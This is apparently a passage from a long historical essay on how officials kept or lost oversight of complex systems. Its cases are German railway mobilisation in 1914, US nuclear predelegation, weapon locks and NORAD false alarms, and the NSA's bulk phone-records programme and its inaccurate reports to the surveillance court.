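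Mobilisation by rail grew enormously between 1864 and 1914. In its 1864 war with Denmark, Prussia moved just over 15,000 men and 4,600 horses 175 miles by rail in six days, according to HistoryNet. By 1914, the first stage of German mobilisation alone required 20,800 trains for 2,070,000 men and 118,000 horses, according to planners' figures in Ham's *War by train timetable*. For the journey to the front, Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962), as quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), counts 11,000 trains running ten minutes apart. These trains had to assemble seven armies on a 500-kilometre front, and Davie's *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* identifies the railway bridges over the Rhine as the bottleneck.

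Staff officers and railway managers reviewed the military timetable every year. *Railroads Mobilization-4* describes the standard train, which had 110 axles and goods wagons that each held 40 men or eight horses. According to The National Archives in London, every unit had to be ready at a set hour to board a particular train for a particular place.

The staff had good reason to dislike changes. If trains run ten minutes apart, one that blocks the line for an hour holds up six others. Each train also has to come back empty for its next load, so sending one to the wrong end of the country leaves a later battalion without transport. Food and ammunition travel separately and have to arrive where the men do.

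Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly expected short wars in which the attacker had the advantage, even though machine guns and barbed wire were making defence stronger. Delay seemed dangerous because, if attackers did have the advantage, the army that assembled first might win before its enemy was ready.

Germany's plan depended on speed more than most. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, traces it to a memorandum that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, wrote in December 1905. Nearly the whole army would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilisation, and then turn on Russia. Schlieffen set out where the troops should be on each day of the advance, but nobody ever worked out the plan for the later war against Russia.

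In 1913 his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, dropped the staff's separate plan for deploying mainly against Russia. From then on, Stein writes, Germany effectively could not fight Russia without attacking France first.

### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

Kaiser Wilhelm signed the mobilisation order at about five in the afternoon. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, who wrongly believed that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would keep France neutral. Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke to march the whole army east.

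In Tuchman's version, Moltke answered, "It cannot be done." He said the arrangements had taken a year of work and could not now be changed. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, he also warned that changing them would leave an "unorganized mass of armed men" in the east without proper food or supplies. The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." Most of this dialogue comes from recollections Moltke wrote after losing his command that autumn, when he had good reason to stress that he had been given no choice.

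Wilhelm gave way on the railway deployment but still tried to avoid war with France. In a telegram to King George V, which Weapons and Warfare reprints, he said that for "technical reasons" he could not countermand the mobilisation, but that he would refrain from attacking France if the British fleet and army guaranteed French neutrality. He evidently thought he could let the army assemble in the west and choose its enemy afterwards.

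He also managed to stop one movement. In Tuchman's account, an aide telephoned and telegraphed the headquarters of the 16th Division to keep it out of Luxembourg, whose railways the plan needed. One detachment had already crossed the border and seized a station, so a second party drove after it and called it back. Later that night King George replied that there must have been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser then told Moltke to do as he liked, and the army went west without anyone finding out whether it could have gone east.

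### Staab's claim that the railways could have done it

General Hermann von Staabs (usually "Staab" in English accounts) had run the General Staff's railway section before Wilhelm Groener took over in 1912, though some English accounts say Staabs still ran it in August 1914. He heard about the exchange only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. He replied with *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* (Staabs, 1925), or "Deployment on Two Fronts", an 85-page book with maps, tables and charts. According to the military writer Tsouras (2013), the book claims that Germany could have moved four armies, a million men in all, east in ten days. In Tuchman's account of the book, the four armies could have been in the east by 15 August, two weeks after the order, while the other three defended the west.

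Both writers accept the claim, and Staabs certainly knew the railways. *Germany's Railway System*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 4 August 1914, had repeated a similar confident assertion that the railways could carry the entire army across the country with only slight changes to the everyday timetable.

But Staabs was working eleven years later, with no war about to start. His task was also easier, since he planned to move only four armies and Wilhelm had wanted to move all seven. A train timetable would not have given the generals a plan for what to do after they arrived, and Moltke was worried about supplies as well as transport.

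The book's date is another reason for caution, because Staabs was writing for readers who already wanted to believe that Moltke had been wrong. Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* describes how retired officers argued from 1920 that Schlieffen had left a nearly infallible plan and that Moltke had ruined it. The first volume of the official history made the same case in 1925, the year Staabs published. Zuber's own theory, that there never was a Schlieffen Plan, has met wide opposition, but the campaign against Moltke's reputation is not in serious doubt.

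The railways could probably have taken a large part of the army east, though later and in worse order than the western deployment. But Moltke was right that nobody had such a plan ready that evening. He himself had dropped the eastern plan the year before. The historian Hans Delbrück argued that Germany should always have planned to defend in the west, which would have made the march through Belgium unnecessary. *Hans Delbrück über den deutschen Aufmarsch von 1914* adds that Britain might then have stayed neutral, at least for a while.

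### When the chancellor and the Kaiser learned about Liège

Moltke had also made the plan more urgent by leaving the Netherlands out of the invasion so that Germany could keep trading through Dutch ports during a blockade. Two armies then had to squeeze through a narrow strip of Belgium, where the fortress of Liège covered the main roads and railways. Moltke therefore planned to seize Liège by surprise, using troops who would set off before their reservists arrived.

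This removed the pause between mobilisation and war. An army that has assembled on its own side of the border can wait there while diplomats talk, but the Liège force had to cross into Belgium within days.

*August 3, 1914* reports that only the General Staff knew of the surprise attack, and that it took particular care to keep the secret from the Kaiser because he gossiped. Even the officers who had to carry it out learned of it late. The same account judges that the plan rested on wishful thinking, but because the plan was secret, nobody outside the staff could point this out. The first assaults went badly, and the last forts held out until 16 August.

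The civilians had known for some time that the army's plan involved marching through Belgium, and Stein writes that they "explicitly" approved its operational planning. But they do not seem to have known how soon the march would begin. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* says that the chancellor learned only on 1 August how far the plan would limit his diplomacy, and that nobody had told the politicians about the assault on Liège in advance. Other historians say he learned of the Liège attack on 31 July. On either date, he had at most a day or so to rethink his policy before Germany mobilised. It is less clear when the Kaiser found out. He must have known by 4 August, when German troops entered Belgium, but his attempt to turn the army round on 1 August suggests that he did not yet understand how quickly it had to attack.

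### Russia's choice between partial and general mobilisation

The Russian government had a similar argument with its generals. Its western frontier had six military districts, three facing Germany and three facing Austria-Hungary, according to HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe*. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, at first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, as a warning that would not threaten Germany. Staff officers objected that they had no proper plan for this and that improvising one would disrupt a later general mobilisation.

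Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, changed it to a partial one that night after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm, and gave in to his generals the next day, agreeing to general mobilisation again. According to the Russian foreign ministry's own diary, the chief of staff promised to then smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel the order again.

Russia's leaders had already begun military preparations after meetings on 24 and 25 July. These would shorten a later mobilisation, and the leaders tried to keep them secret. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) notes that on 29 July Sazonov "solemnly assured" the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, which was untrue. The Germans found out about the preparations anyway.

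### Whether the statesmen lost control or gave it up

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a sentence Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. Tuchman likewise described heads of state who tried to back away but could not escape their military schedules. Liège and the Kaiser's failed order are the best evidence for this view. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation "mistaken", though it adds that her book was valuable during the Cuban missile crisis.

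The American historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the statesmen understood what mobilisation meant and chose it anyway. He reasons that the Russians hid their early preparations because they knew Germany would have to respond. Germany's plan worked only if Russia was slow, so every day of Russian preparation made it less likely to succeed. When German generals demanded action in the last days of July, they were reacting to reports of Russian preparations, so the timetable alone does not explain their haste.

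Trachtenberg also questions whether there was a peaceful settlement for the timetables to interrupt. Nobody in any capital had given much thought to the terms. Governments became interested in negotiating only when war looked likely, much as two sides in a lawsuit may settle on the morning of the trial. Mobilisation therefore helped to start the talks, although it later cut them short. He accepts the argument that Russia's general mobilisation stopped diplomacy from running its course, calling it "largely correct" as long as nobody takes it too far.

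Bethmann Hollweg's behaviour fits parts of both accounts. Until 29 July his government thought that Russia was bluffing and that Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia alone. This was an illusion of control over diplomacy rather than trains. On that day, Moltke warned him in the memorandum published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914) that a wider war was coming and that France would probably join it. After hearing of Russia's partial mobilisation, the chancellor telegraphed Vienna at three in the morning to demand that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. He therefore knew the general danger before Germany mobilised, even if he did not know about Liège. He later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", as Jarausch reports in *The illusion of limited war* (2012).

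Two other contributors to the exchange with Trachtenberg think the order of the mobilisations matters much less. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement because Russia was growing stronger every year. Stephen Schuker similarly says that Germany's governing elite was the only one looking for an excuse to strike first. If they are right, Germany's leaders lost very little control that they wanted to keep. The telegram to Vienna counts against this view, although Bethmann Hollweg may have sent it partly to shift the blame to Russia.

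Taylor's claim is too strong for the crisis as a whole, since political leaders chose to risk war several times before the troop trains ran. It fits the last two days in Berlin better, when the Kaiser wanted an option that his staff had stopped preparing. Even then, the civilians were partly responsible for their position. Stein writes that they had "voluntarily submitted" to the army's authority over operational plans. A chancellor who had approved an invasion of Belgium could also have asked how soon it would start.

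### The four questions in 1914

Germany's leaders could not see what their mobilisation order would set in motion, or which alternatives they still had. The trains ran to the timetable and nobody lost track of them, so this failure differed from the loss of oversight that a broken instrument causes.

A small group of officers in the General Staff knew about Liège, and Moltke knew that no eastern plan existed. The Kaiser did not know about Liège, and apparently did not know that there was no eastern plan. He was wrong to think he could turn the army round with a single order, unless Staabs was right. If Staabs was right, Moltke underestimated his own control, because he treated the movement as unstoppable when he could have redirected much of it. Moltke seems to have answered on the spot, without asking the railway section.

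Nothing suggests that Moltke disbelieved what he told the Kaiser, so if he was wrong, the mistake was honest. The General Staff, however, withheld the Liège plan deliberately, which distinguishes this case from the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. The need for surprise was a good reason to keep the plan from the talkative Kaiser, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the chancellor, who could not conduct diplomacy sensibly without knowing how many days he had.

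The attack revealed the Liège plan. Most of the rest came out because Germany lost the war. The new republic published the old government's diplomatic documents in 1919, Moltke's family published his recollections in 1922, and defeated generals wrote many books in the following years about who was to blame.

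## Nuclear weapons, 1957–1980: secret delegation, locks and false alarms

By the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower had secretly authorised a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. His successors kept the arrangement. During the Cold War, American leaders nevertheless told the public that only the president could order the use of these weapons. The government relied on locks and warning computers to prevent an unauthorised or mistaken launch, but these later raised doubts too.

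### What Eisenhower allowed his commanders to do

Political scientists call this kind of advance permission predelegation. Eisenhower first gave it in late 1956, when he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles. This chronology comes from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), by the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified records.

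Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the four emergencies that the instructions covered: a submarine firing missiles at the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major Soviet or Chinese assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place.

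A commander's freedom to act depended on the target. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set out the rules in a 1964 memo that the National Security Archive has summarised. Commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines on the high seas that threatened the United States. Otherwise, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president "consistent with the preservation of his command". If the Soviet Union attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of SAC was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, a commander could strike back at the attackers but not at the Soviet Union.

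For forces overseas, the instructions made little distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks. According to Burr, for example, if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany by conventional means, the head of the European Command could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower had reservations about delegating this authority and kept tightening the wording of the instructions. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He did not want commanders to pass the authority down without his approval. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. Eisenhower helped to edit his instructions, unlike Kaiser Wilhelm, who had signed a mobilisation order without understanding the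 plan behind it.

John F. Kennedy let the instructions stand, although Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. They were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In January 1963, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to launch. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and Lyndon Johnson approved them. Research by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s.

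### The case for the policy and for keeping it secret

The main argument for predelegation was speed. By the late 1960s, the radars watching for missiles from submarines off the coast could give as little as three minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In that time somebody had to find the president and explain the situation, and a missile aimed at Washington might kill him first. If only he could give the order, one successful strike could leave nobody authorized to use the arsenal, which might tempt the Soviet Union to try.

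Presidents also hoped that written limits would keep a small war from growing. Without them, a commander in Germany who had lost contact with Washington would have had to guess what the president wanted. Under the instructions, he at least knew not to bomb the Soviet Union in response to an attack on his own troops. But the National Security Archive points out that the first comprehensive nuclear war plan, completed in 1960, called for a massive initial attack, and that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

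Bundy's objection is also hard to answer. Predelegation would matter most when communications had failed and nobody was sure what was happening, which is when a commander would be most likely to misjudge the situation.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave a candid reason for secrecy at the June 1958 meeting. He thought the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secrecy also had a military purpose, since an enemy who knew the exact conditions for using the weapons could plan around them.

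These reasons don't justify everything officials hid. Predelegation could deter a strike on Washington only if Moscow suspected it existed. The government could therefore have announced that retaliation did not depend on the president's survival and kept the details secret. Dulles's argument is also uncomfortable because it meant withholding the rules from countries where American commanders might use the weapons.

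### Johnson's denial in the 1964 campaign

Senator Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent in the 1964 election, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. In a speech in Seattle on 16 September, he told voters that the president alone was responsible for controlling nuclear weapons and controlled their use in all foreseeable circumstances.

That wording is arguably defensible, since a president who delegates authority is in a sense still exercising it, but Bundy evidently thought this defence was weak. On 22 September he advised Johnson to make a statement about predelegation in case Eisenhower brought "charges of deception". The next day he wrote him a summary of the instructions Johnson had approved in March. Johnson might have forgotten the details when he first denied the policy, but Bundy's memo reminded him of them, and he still did not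 correct the record.

The instructions became public slowly. Burr thinks a 1983 article by the historian David Rosenberg may contain the earliest published reference to them. The National Security Archive began requesting the documents in 1993 and published heavily censored versions in March 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the White House would not comment. Later that year a government appeals panel released fuller texts of Eisenhower's guidelines and Bundy's memo, and in April 2001 it released most of the detailed instructions. The Defense Department apparently objected to releasing the rest because some of it related to current war plans.

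In one series of decisions, the panel overruled government agencies on 81 of 96 documents, so an agency's wish to keep a document secret was poor evidence that publishing it would do harm.

### Coded locks

Rules about who may use a weapon do not physically prevent anyone else from using it. American custody of nuclear weapons in Europe was weak around 1960. Allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs that were supposed to remain under American control. Members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured the bases in 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who later recalled seeing armed fighters with allied markings at the end of a runway, guarded by one young American sentry with a rifle. The sentry could hardly have stopped an allied unit from taking the bombs.

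In June 1962 Kennedy ordered "permissive links" for the weapons in NATO countries. These locks, now known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

A lock gives control to whoever holds the code. If the president had kept every code to himself, predelegation would have been useless, because a commander who had lost contact with him could not have armed the weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" problem: the weapons must always work when the president wants them to and never at any other time. A stricter lock helps prevent unwanted detonations but may also stop a weapon from working when the president wants to use it.

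Blair, who had served on Minuteman missile launch crews in the 1970s, claimed in 2004 that SAC had made the locks on those missiles pointless. According to him, McNamara had insisted on the locks, and SAC installed them but set every digit of the code to zero because it feared delays in wartime. The crews' checklist told them to make sure the dials showed only zeros. Officers still had to turn their keys together, but they needed no secret code from outside to launch. Blair wrote that SAC introduced real codes only in 1977. When he told McNamara about the zeros in 2004, the former defence secretary was outraged.

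About ten years later, the Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair could speak from experience about his own checklist, but he was not at SAC headquarters when the codes were chosen in the 1960s. The Air Force had access to the records, but also an obvious interest in denying the story. If Blair was right, McNamara was mistakenly confident for about forty years while officers below him knew better, but if the Air Force was right, his outrage in 2004 was misplaced.

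### How the warning system worked

Even with perfect locks, a president's decision would depend on what the warning system reported. Hart and Goldwater, who had run against Johnson, described that system for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. These three posts also received some data directly from the satellites and certain radars, so their officers could check NORAD's figures.

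When something suspicious appeared, the command posts held a conference call. The lowest level was the missile display conference. Officers held 1,544 routine ones in 1979, or about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, or about twelve a day. They held another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to assess possible threats to North America. The next level, the threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There were four of these in 1979 and 1980. The president would join only a missile attack conference, which nobody had ever convened.

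False alarms had reached the middle level before the famous ones. In *Daily Report Item*, Colonel William Odom (1978), military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described a seven-minute conference in June 1978 that ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of the radar systems. Odom himself joined such a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after a West Coast radar mistook a piece of rocket falling from orbit for a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

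### The alarm of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not on board.

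Defence Secretary Harold Brown then wrote Carter a three-page memo, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to Brzezinski. Brown wrote that the incident "causes me real concern" and that NORAD's computers still had bugs. He nevertheless found the system "fundamentally sound", because people had overridden the machine's mistake. He ended with three reassuring points to stress if Congress, the press or allies raised questions. In the one-page cover note, Brzezinski told Carter that Brown had concluded that the system "has been vindicated". He left out Brown's concern, much as engineers' caveats were lost in the reports that Diane Vaughan studied at NASA.

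The cause was also less clear than the public was told. After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, test software had "inexplicably" moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer, but the request was turned down for lack of money. The wrong-tape story put the blame on one careless employee rather than on whoever had turned down the request.

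### Brezhnev's letter and the American reply

On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message to Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) passed on the text. Brezhnev had seen reports that nobody told Carter or Brown about the alarm while it was happening. He complained that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice without the knowledge of the President". He wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". The Soviet warning system failed to meet that standard in 1983, when it produced a false alarm.

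In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that Brezhnev's message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and urged a sharp reply. NATO was to decide on 12 December whether to put new American missiles in Europe, and Odom feared the Soviets would use the alarm to turn public opinion against the missiles.

Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed. In a State Department note of 16 November 1979, he wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". He asked whether Americans would not also be worried if they learned of a similar Soviet alert. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted a politer one acknowledging that Brezhnev's concern was understandable. But he still wrote in it that the safeguards worked reliably, and he left out his own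 worry about complacency.

Vance accidentally approved a harsher version of the American reply and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December, an American official gave the Soviet embassy the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". Two weeks later, the Soviets responded that they had raised a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted an argument.

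The State Department gave America's allies a more reassuring account than Carter had received. Its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told diplomats to stress that staff had recognised the test data as false almost immediately and that the safeguards had worked. It did not mention Brown's "real concern" or the take-off of the president's command aircraft. It attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan has since found that there was no such alert. The motive was clear enough, since the telegram also warned that the Soviets might use the alarm to influence the missile decision. Dulles had also worried, 21 years earlier, about how the allies would respond to the truth.

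### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former CIA director who had worked for Brzezinski, told the best-known story about these alarms in his 1996 memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

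In 2012 the National Security Archive repeated as fact the story that Odom woke Brzezinski during a false alarm, and dated it to 9 November 1979. But that alarm took place in the morning, after Washington had gone to work. Kimball (2019) places the call on 3 June 1980, when an alarm did begin in the middle of the night. Records that the Archive published in 2020 cast doubt on this date too. Odom wrote to Brzezinski about the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." It would be odd to tell him this if he had woken him with the news. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes Odom's call of October 1979, which people may have confused with the larger alarms when they retold the story.

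The doubt about whether Brzezinski was called that day affects who was hiding what. In November 1979, the *New York Times* cited sources who said the warning had not been urgent enough for anyone to notify top officials. The Archive argued in 2012 that this was misleading because Brzezinski had received a call. If nobody called him that day, the newspaper's sources were telling the truth. Brezhnev was also right on his main point, since Brown's memo confirms that officers saw no need for the conference that would have included the president.

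### The alarms of May and June 1980

The next alarms began in a part of the system that NORAD could not observe. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

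NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no way of knowing what it was transmitting to the other posts. It learned of the errors only when the recipients reported them.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the backup centre's showed 9,000, each for about six seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began to investigate. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that random twos do not explain the figure of 9,000.

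The same article reconstructs what happened on 3 June. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

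By then all the command posts thought the data were false. Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended at 2:57. Hart and Goldwater say the upgrade was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation far too generous, because the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. They had data directly from the sensors but kept following procedures that a faulty display had triggered, which looks like a mild case of automation bias.

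NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and a program that engineers had installed to catch it failed to do so. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC, whose crews had started their engines again, stayed on alert for 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) informed Brzezinski the same day. Brzezinski (1980) noted that the president had learned of the first June alarm from a fact sheet on the morning of 5 June, when nobody yet knew the cause.

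### What Brown told Carter and the public

On 7 June, Brown sent Carter the memo now published as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). He wrote that the alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation "very serious", though he still trusted the people who read the displays. To protect confidence in the system at home and in Moscow, he proposed to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

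The *Washington Post* had reported the first alarm the day before, so it was too late to keep the alarms quiet. On 13 June, Brown suggested answers for Carter to give the press. According to *Time*, he wrote that there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer data. Three days later, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Dobrynin that false signals created no danger of war, since people had to judge them first. When journalists asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

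Brown seems to have been sincere about the human safeguards, because he praised them in secret memos too. He was more selective in what he disclosed about the machines. The public heard about a cheap chip, but in July he told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The alarm of 28 May, which Brown had described to Carter in June, stayed out of the public record until 2012.

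His claim of "no chance" also went beyond what anyone could know. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had all ended safely. But if the safeguards failed one time in ten, there would still be a 66% chance of four successes in a row (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Sagan argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time.

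Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, since starting a bomber's engines is a precaution that crews can easily reverse. Yet they told the public much that Brown had not, including the number of conferences and NORAD's inability to see its own messages. By October 1980, NORAD had added a display of its outgoing warnings and stopped using the attack format to test its lines. SAC's duty officers also had new instructions to, under most conditions, compare NORAD's figures with the direct data before sending out the crews.

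### The four questions, 1957–1980

| | Predelegation | Minuteman codes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | It gave senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons without the president in certain emergencies | According to Blair, the locks opened with a code of zeros; the Air Force denies it | It showed attacks that were not happening, and officers sent up aircraft or had bomber crews start their engines |
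| Who knew, and when? | Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson and a small circle of officials and commanders, from the start | If Blair is right, SAC knew from the start and McNamara learned in 2004 | Officers knew within minutes that the warnings were false; Carter had details within days |
| What did they say, and to whom? | Johnson denied to voters that the authority existed | If Blair is right, SAC let McNamara believe that the locks worked | Brown told Carter of serious computer problems; officials stressed the safeguards to the press, allies and Moscow |
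| What brought the truth out? | A historian, the National Security Archive's requests and a government appeals panel | Blair's account, which remains disputed | Press reports and a Senate inquiry, followed decades later by declassified memos |

Johnson concealed what he knew. Eisenhower controlled the policy on paper, but no one ever tested how a commander would have used the authority in a war. Blair's word and the Air Force's denial are not enough to settle the Minuteman case. In 1980 NORAD learned within minutes that the alarm was false, and Brown was frank with the president but guarded with everyone else.

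Security justifies part of that caution, and would also have justified Johnson in refusing to discuss predelegation. But it is a poor excuse for denying to voters that the policy existed when they were choosing between him and an opponent who had raised it.

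## The NSA's telephone records system, 2006–2019

In May 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk under orders from a secret court. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers discovered that the agency had broken one of the court's main conditions every day since the orders began, and that its reports to the court had described the system inaccurately. The government released many of the orders and filings in 2013, so anyone can compare what officials told the judges with what they wrote to each other.

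### What the court allowed

The NSA had collected call records since 2001 on the president's authority alone. On 24 May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) brought the programme under a law that lets the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court's federal judges usually hear only from the government before ruling on surveillance requests. They then reviewed the order about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases.

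The records listed the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said or the subscribers' names. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) explains why the NSA wanted them. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency intercepted seven calls from Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. It had collected the calls overseas, where the signal didn't include the caller's number, so analysts wrongly concluded that he was abroad. He was living in San Diego, which American phone records might have shown.

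Nearly all the records concerned people who were not suspected of anything, so the court limited how the agency could search the records. An analyst could start only from a number that met the "reasonable articulable suspicion" test, which required specific facts linking it to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. If the number belonged to an American, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities the First Amendment protects, such as political speech, and the agency's lawyers had to check this.

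The analyst could start with an approved number and look up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then their contacts. The agency called each step a hop. If every number had 50 contacts and none overlapped, three hops would reach 127,550 numbers (50 + 2,500 + 125,000). The test for approving the first number was therefore the main protection for everyone else.

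### The alert list

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day a computer compared the list with the incoming phone records and with calls the agency had collected by other means, and notified staff of any match. For example, if a foreign number on the list had called someone in Ohio, a supervisor would receive an alert and could decide whether the foreign number met the suspicion test.

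On 15 January 2009, the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 had passed the test. The other 15,900 (89%) had not, and the agency had never assessed some of them. Comparing these 15,900 numbers with the court-ordered records was itself a search that the orders prohibited.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explained the mistake in a sworn declaration attached to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The orders restricted access to "archived data". He wrote that NSA staff used that term for records already stored in the database where analysts worked, so the people who designed the list thought the rule did not cover records that were still arriving. They did limit automatic searches of the stored records. An alert from an approved number could start one, but an alert from an unapproved number could not.

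An agency lawyer approved this procedure on 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order. The procedure did not explicitly say that the list would include unapproved numbers, though a careful reader could have worked it out.

### How the false description reached the court

In its first report to the court on the programme, in August 2006, the agency stated that staff checked each foreign number against the suspicion test and that, if a number failed, "it is not placed on the alert list". This description was false, and the agency repeated it in similar form in every later report up to December 2008.

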